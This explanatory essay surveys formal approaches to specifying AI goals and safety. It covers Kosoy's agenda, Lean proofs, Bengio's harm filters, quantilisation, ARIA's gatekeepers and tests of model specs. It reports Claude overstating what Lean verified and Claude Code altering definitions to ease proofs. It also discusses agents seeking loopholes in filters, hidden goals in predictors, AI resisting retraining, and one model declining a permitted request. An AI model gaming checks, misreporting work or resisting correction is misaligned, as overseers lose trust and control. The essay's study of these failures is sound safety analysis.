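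Compilers and cryptographic code are much easier to specify because people broadly agree about what they should do. Human wants seem more like PDF, where there is less agreement. COSI's defenders can reply that it only has to locate a person and infer the rest, but the problem of coarse-grained agents suggests that "agent" and "user" may also be hard to define precisely.

### Cheap proofs and the right theorem

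AI now produces machine-checked proofs of major theorems. Kearns and Roth (2026), in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, report that AI tools can write rigorous proofs from high-level sketches. Many researchers use Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. These tools make it much easier to find out what a set of definitions implies, but the definitions still have to mean what people intended. Naskręcki (2026), in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, warns that a proof can pass Lean's checks even when the theorem it proves is not the intended one.

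Suppose researchers proved that COSI's AI serves the user in every hypothesis that contains exactly one user. If they had accidentally defined "agent" so strictly that nothing qualified, no hypothesis would contain a user, and the theorem would be true of any AI. Lean would still accept the proof, so to catch the mistake someone would have to think to ask for a second theorem, showing that at least one realistic hypothesis contains exactly one user.

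Researchers in a neighbouring area have already met this kind of problem. *What comes with cheap math?* (2026) describes a project on when people can justifiably trust AI, in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote proofs in Lean. Several times, there were big gaps between what Claude claimed in English and what Lean had verified. It is easy to make a theorem provable by adding assumptions, and Lean can't distinguish a good model of the world from a bad one.

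*ECONCSLIB* (Garg, 2026) formalizes research in economics and computation in Lean. A language model writes the code, Lean checks it, and people, with help from a language model, verify that the formal statements match the claims in the original papers.

In *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a 2026 funding request, a mathematician offered to translate work by Kosoy and others into Lean. AI would write most of the proofs, but the mathematician would write the definitions and theorem statements by hand and add small theorems to check that the definitions made sense. One reason for this caution was that the AI tool Claude Code had occasionally changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove.

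The request was for at least $7,000 and had attracted no bids. No finished Lean version of Kosoy's theory seems to exist. COSI isn't ready for one because its description is still informal. The mathematician also conceded that the field lacks good definitions more than it lacks proofs, and has no good mathematical definition of "safe".

It is unclear whether AI could also write the definitions. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, suggests that knowing what a human wants may be inseparable from being human. If that is true, it also counts against COSI, which relies on an AI to work out what its user wants. But the essay offers this only as a suspicion, and AI can help with the definitions whether or not it is true. A system that proves major theorems could search every definition in the agenda for counterexamples like the ones Kosoy's readers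 found. Automated deduction therefore helps most with the second of Kosoy's theoretical checks.

### Launching before everyone agrees

As a further condition, Kosoy told the critic that CORAL would go ahead when it could no longer wait for even stronger validation, because other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to coordinate on a pause. She said the group wanted thoughtful criticism and would publicly support a global moratorium on AI that applied to CORAL too. Without a moratorium, she would not promise to wait for an academic consensus she expects never to come.

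Her reasoning is sound if the facts are as she describes. Suppose COSI had a 40% chance of going well and the rival project 5%. Launching COSI would be the better choice, although nobody would accept those odds if a moratorium allowed another thirty years of testing. But the people who most believed in the theory would be estimating the 40%, under extreme time pressure. Other developers could use the same argument to justify launching first.

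The testing may also be far from complete by then. Kosoy described CORAL as a team of two that had spent about $400,000 in a year, and AI is advancing quickly. Her conditions don't specify what result would count as failing a test. If CORAL wrote down those criteria now, while nobody is under pressure to launch, outsiders could later judge whether COSI had passed.

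## Can the harm from a wrong specification be limited?

If CORAL launched COSI because a rival was about to finish something worse, the AI would be pursuing a definition that nobody had finished checking. Its designers would want to limit the harm from any remaining mistake. They could give the AI several definitions, ask less of it, specify only a few outcomes it must never cause, or write the instructions in English instead of mathematics. All of these can help, but each still depends on getting another definition right.

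### Caution across several readings

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. One of its jobs would be to check the actions of other AIs. Given a safety rule and a proposed action, it would list the plausible readings of the rule, estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and block the action if that probability is too high.

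Suppose an AI runs a town's water plant under the rule "don't harm the residents". On one reading, harm means injuries within a year. A second reading adds financial losses, and a third adds illnesses that appear decades later. Plan A switches to a cheaper chemical that may cause such illnesses, and plan B keeps the current one. The table shows how good each plan is under each reading.

| | Injuries (weight 0.48) | Financial losses too (0.48) | Later illnesses too (0.04) | Average | Worst case |
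|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 10 | −100 | 5.6 | −100 |
| Plan B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.52 | 3 |

Plan A does better on average, because the only reading under which it does badly has little weight, but plan B does better in the worst case. The average is also sensitive to weights that nobody can measure precisely. If the third reading had 6% of the weight and the others shared the rest equally, plan B would do better on average too.

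Scientist AI would use a threshold instead. Plan A has a 4% chance of violating the rule, so a 1% threshold blocks it and a 5% threshold allows it. Bengio and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which blocks an action if harm is plausible under any reasonable reading. Somebody has to decide whether a reading with a 4% weight is reasonable. If every conceivable reading counted, the AI could do nothing, since even changing the taste of the water harms the residents in some sense.

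Another problem with comparing worst cases is that utility functions have no natural zero. Adding 110 to both plans' scores under the third reading doesn't change which plan ranks higher under that reading, or by how much. But the worst scores are then 10 for plan A and 3 for plan B, so plan A has the better worst case.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, avoid this by comparing each answer the AI might give with giving no answer. Their system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least α:

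ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)) ≥ α

Here p₁ is the probability of the harm if the system releases the answer, and p₀ is the probability if it doesn't. A rise from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by 0.70, and a rise from one in a million to two in a million increases them by 0.69. The rule therefore treats any doubling of a small risk almost the same, however small the risk was. The rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which isn't always true. If the AI at the water plant stopped sending instructions to the pumps, people could fall ill.

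None of these methods helps if all the readings share a flaw. Suppose plan C pumps water out of a neighbouring town's reservoir and scores 9, 9 and 8, because the people who lose their water aren't residents. Plan C has the best average (8.96) and the best worst case (8), and no threshold would block it. The water company meant to protect everyone, but it wrote "residents", and every reading contains that mistake. A robot that defers to people because it is unsure of their reward function has the same weakness if every candidate it considers is wrong.

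In the 2026 design, the AI must not confidently rule out the intended reading unless the data logically exclude it. This would help if the AI understood people well enough to suspect that "residents" was a slip. Bengio and colleagues assume that enough data and computing power will produce this understanding. They leave open which harms the designers should specify, and write that specifying them well enough to withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem".

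They add that the definition of harm needn't be perfect, because only the filter uses it. This is an advantage, since an AI that maximises a wrong definition may seek out the cases where it is most wrong, whereas a filter with a gap only fails to stop some harmful actions. But a capable agent that must get its plans past the filter has a reason to look for gaps. The 2025 paper acknowledges that such an agent might find convoluted readings that get around safety rules, and suggests that stronger guarantees would require limits on the agent's design.

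The filter could also be dangerous if training gave it a hidden goal. The 2026 paper proves that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most R × C. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones at any given level of accuracy, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Nobody has measured either number. The argument that R is small covers only harms that require many coordinated errors, so a single accidental error about the cheap chemical could still make the town ill.

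### Asking less of the AI

An early version of QACI scored entire worlds. An AI with that goal would have to bring about the best world it could, which probably means taking control of the world. In 2023 Orthogonal's researchers changed the formula to score actions instead. They hoped a weaker AI could then do something modest but useful, such as printing a textbook or readable advice on how to survive the most dangerous period of AI development.

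The new formula permits modest actions but doesn't require them. If Maria gives the highest score to a command that builds a superintelligence, the AI will choose that command, and Leake expects something like this to happen. Whether the AI acts modestly therefore depends on Maria's answer and on whether the formula finds it.

Kosoy's proposed Hippocratic principle, published in March 2021, does limit the AI. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* informally describes it as the requirement that an AI should not make things worse than the user would have managed alone, judged by the user's own beliefs. If Nadia has to choose between running such an AI and continuing to think about better designs, running it is at least as good, judged by her own beliefs.

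In simplified form, the principle is:

average over hypotheses of max(0, V_user − V_AI) ≤ ε

V_user is how well Nadia expects things to stand at some later time if she works alone, V_AI is how well she expects them to stand if the AI acts, and ε is a small allowance. The condition must hold whichever later time the designers pick. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under one, the AI does 10 points better than Nadia, and under the other it does 2 points worse. The AI is 4 points better on average, but the formula leaves out the gain and multiplies the 2-point loss by its probability of one half, which gives 1. If ε is 0.1, the loss exceeds the allowance and the AI is not allowed to act.

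An AI could satisfy this by leaving everything to Nadia, so Kosoy also outlined a way for it to be useful. Nadia and the AI share a keyboard, and at each step the AI either presses a key or lets her press one. She regularly forecasts how likely she is to succeed or fail, and how soon, if she carries on alone. The AI learns what she tends to do and which of her actions improve her forecasts.

The AI can't simply choose whatever makes Nadia most optimistic. A cannabis brownie, for example, would raise her forecast of success but lower her real chances. Suppose there is a 1% chance that she would eat one. If the AI draws five actions at random from those she might take and picks the one that leads to the best forecast, the chance that it picks the brownie is at most 5%. In a more general method called quantilisation, the AI chooses at random from the best fraction φ of the user's likely actions,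 which multiplies the chance of any particular mistake by at most 1/φ.

On a hard task this protection could be too weak. If Nadia would almost certainly fail alone, then in most of the cases where she reports success, something may have distorted her judgement. Kosoy proposes that the AI plan only a short way ahead. Nadia may expect to fail eventually, but she rarely expects to fail within the next hour, so if her forecast has improved an hour later, the improvement is probably genuine. The AI can then plan another hour. The remaining risks still add up. If each step had a 1% risk, fifty steps would have a 39% chance of going wrong at some point, so each step would have to be much safer than that.

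A commenter objected that chess programs beat people partly by making moves that people misjudge. Kosoy agreed that an AI limited by the user's judgment would play worse than an unrestricted one and might be unable to compete with an unaligned AI, but thought it might still be good enough. The same commenter thought quantilisation was safe when it produced a slightly lucky version of a human, but that pushing it too hard could produce an unaligned intelligence that picks whichever human-like actions serve its purposes. The commenter also noted Kosoy's reply that her protocol avoids part of this problem because the AI relies on the user's forecasts to judge each step.

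The AI also has to predict Nadia well. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a related method, penalising an AI for departing from what a trusted person would do, can fail when the AI has only a learned prediction of that person. In a situation the person has never faced, a sensible predictor has to allow for unusual behaviour, and a capable AI can exploit that allowance. Today's systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but an experiment with a language model gave some evidence that it matters in practice. Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", so that the AI rules out an action if it is unsure the person would take it.

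Kosoy acknowledges that her principle rests on assumptions. People want an AI that accepts correction because their first design may be flawed, but the part that makes it accept correction may be flawed too. She wrote that designers can only "stop passing the recursive buck" by assuming that some part is right. She assumes that the AI has some reliable, if incomplete, information about the user's policy and preferences.

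This is easier to achieve than a complete account of what Nadia wants for the future. The AI needs to know roughly how she would act over the next hour and whether her forecasts are honest. But it still needs definitions of the user, her beliefs and the corruption of her judgement. One supporter of QACI would like to add the principle to it, but noted that the principle would first have to work without referring directly to anyone's values or beliefs.

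### Proving a few safety properties

Designers could also leave the AI's goal undefined and specify only a few outcomes it must not cause. Designs that come with mathematical evidence that they meet such a specification are called "guaranteed safe AI". In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a programme to build them, now backed by £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA's announcement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AIs within agreed limits in a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

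In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann describes the parts such a guarantee needs: a mathematical model of the system, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a certificate, which is evidence that the modelled system meets the specification. A specification might limit how much more likely a blackout becomes compared with doing nothing. A certificate can be easy to check even if it is very hard to find.

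For example, suppose a grid must stay within 0.5 hertz of its normal frequency. In the model, a controller halves any deviation every second, and disturbances then add at most 0.1. If the deviation is no more than 0.2 now, it will be at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 a second later, and so on for every second after that. This proves that the modelled grid never leaves the safe range. But if real disturbances can reach 0.3, the real grid's deviation can grow from 0.2 to 0.4, then 0.5, then 0.55, so the grid can leave the safe range within three seconds even though the proof is correct for the model.

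The specification can also omit something important. The controller could keep the frequency steady by cutting off a hospital, and the proof would still hold. Such a mistake does limited damage mainly because the controller can only operate a grid. For an AI that can do almost anything, the designers would need to list almost every unacceptable outcome, so they would again face the problem of defining harm.

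Even a perfect list might be impossible to enforce perfectly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves this for guards on language models that can produce any finite text. A guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the rule. An algorithm can do this for a rule against outputting the word "password", but not for a rule against outputting programs that would eventually delete a file, because no algorithm can work out what every program will eventually do. A guard that blocked all such programs would also have to block infinitely many harmless ones. Designers can accept this overblocking if refusals are harmless, but a refusal can create risks of its own.

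ARIA has since changed course. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained that general AI systems had improved so quickly that building specialised ones for the programme no longer made sense. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose gatekeeper workflow. Ammann, who succeeded David Dalrymple as programme director, reports that £18 million originally meant for training AI models has gone to software tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

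This aim is useful, but more modest than controlling any powerful AI. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also funds work to help people write and audit specifications, and to decide whose views about acceptable risk those specifications should reflect.

### Guidance in ordinary language

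AI companies mostly give models written guidance and let them interpret it. One argument for this is that readers can recover from mistakes in ordinary language. Some theorem provers can prove anything once they accept a single false statement, whereas a person who reads a memo with one wrong sentence can usually work out what the writer meant. A participant in an online debate about AI goals replied that a computer still has to turn the words into something mathematical. Designers who write in English therefore leave the formalisation to the AI.

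Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how well such guidance settles hard cases. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two. One request was for a short statement, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve IT costs. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected 300,000 distinct ones. They had twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI respond, then scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value.

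At least two of the models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000. Some disagreement was expected because the companies have different guidance and the researchers chose scenarios in which good values conflict. A more informative test compared five OpenAI models with OpenAI's own document, the only detailed one that was public at the time. Three models, including one of the five, judged the answers. They found fault with all five answers in 0.7% of the scenarios where the tested models largely agreed and 9.7% of those where the tested models disagreed most.

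In some of those cases, no answer could have complied with all of the document's rules. Models had to assume that users have good intentions and also avoid helping with dangerous activities. If someone asked for risky information that had a legitimate use in research, both helping and refusing broke a rule.

The judges also disagreed about what the document meant. Any two of them gave the same verdict only 68% to 77% of the time. In one case, a user asked the model to turn a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into slang and emojis for social media, and the model declined. One judge approved because the document lets a model push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests. Another objected because the document allows users to transform their own material. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most disagreements came from different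 interpretations rather than carelessness.

Developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, which may interpret guidance more consistently. Contradictions in the guidance will remain until the company removes them, but tests like this one show which passages to rewrite, and the company can then train the model again. An error in a formal specification is much harder to repair after launch if the AI resists changes to its goal.

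Defenders of formal specifications can reply that written guidance may fail in ways nobody can describe beforehand. A critic of QACI can describe exactly what would go wrong if a second copy of the random file existed, and a mathematician can try to prove that the copy wouldn't change the formula's result. Nobody can describe as exactly how a model's understanding of "harm" would fail, because it depends on billions of numbers that no one wrote. The model might use the word as people do in every test but use it differently in a situation nobody has imagined.

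Stating a specification mathematically makes its flaws easier to find, but this helps only if someone finds them in time. Kosoy's readers found a false conjecture in her agenda because she had stated it precisely. But a water company could prove a great deal about "residents" without noticing that its definition leaves out the next town. Finding flaws early matters most when the AI is powerful enough to resist retraining, because rewriting its guidance would then change nothing.
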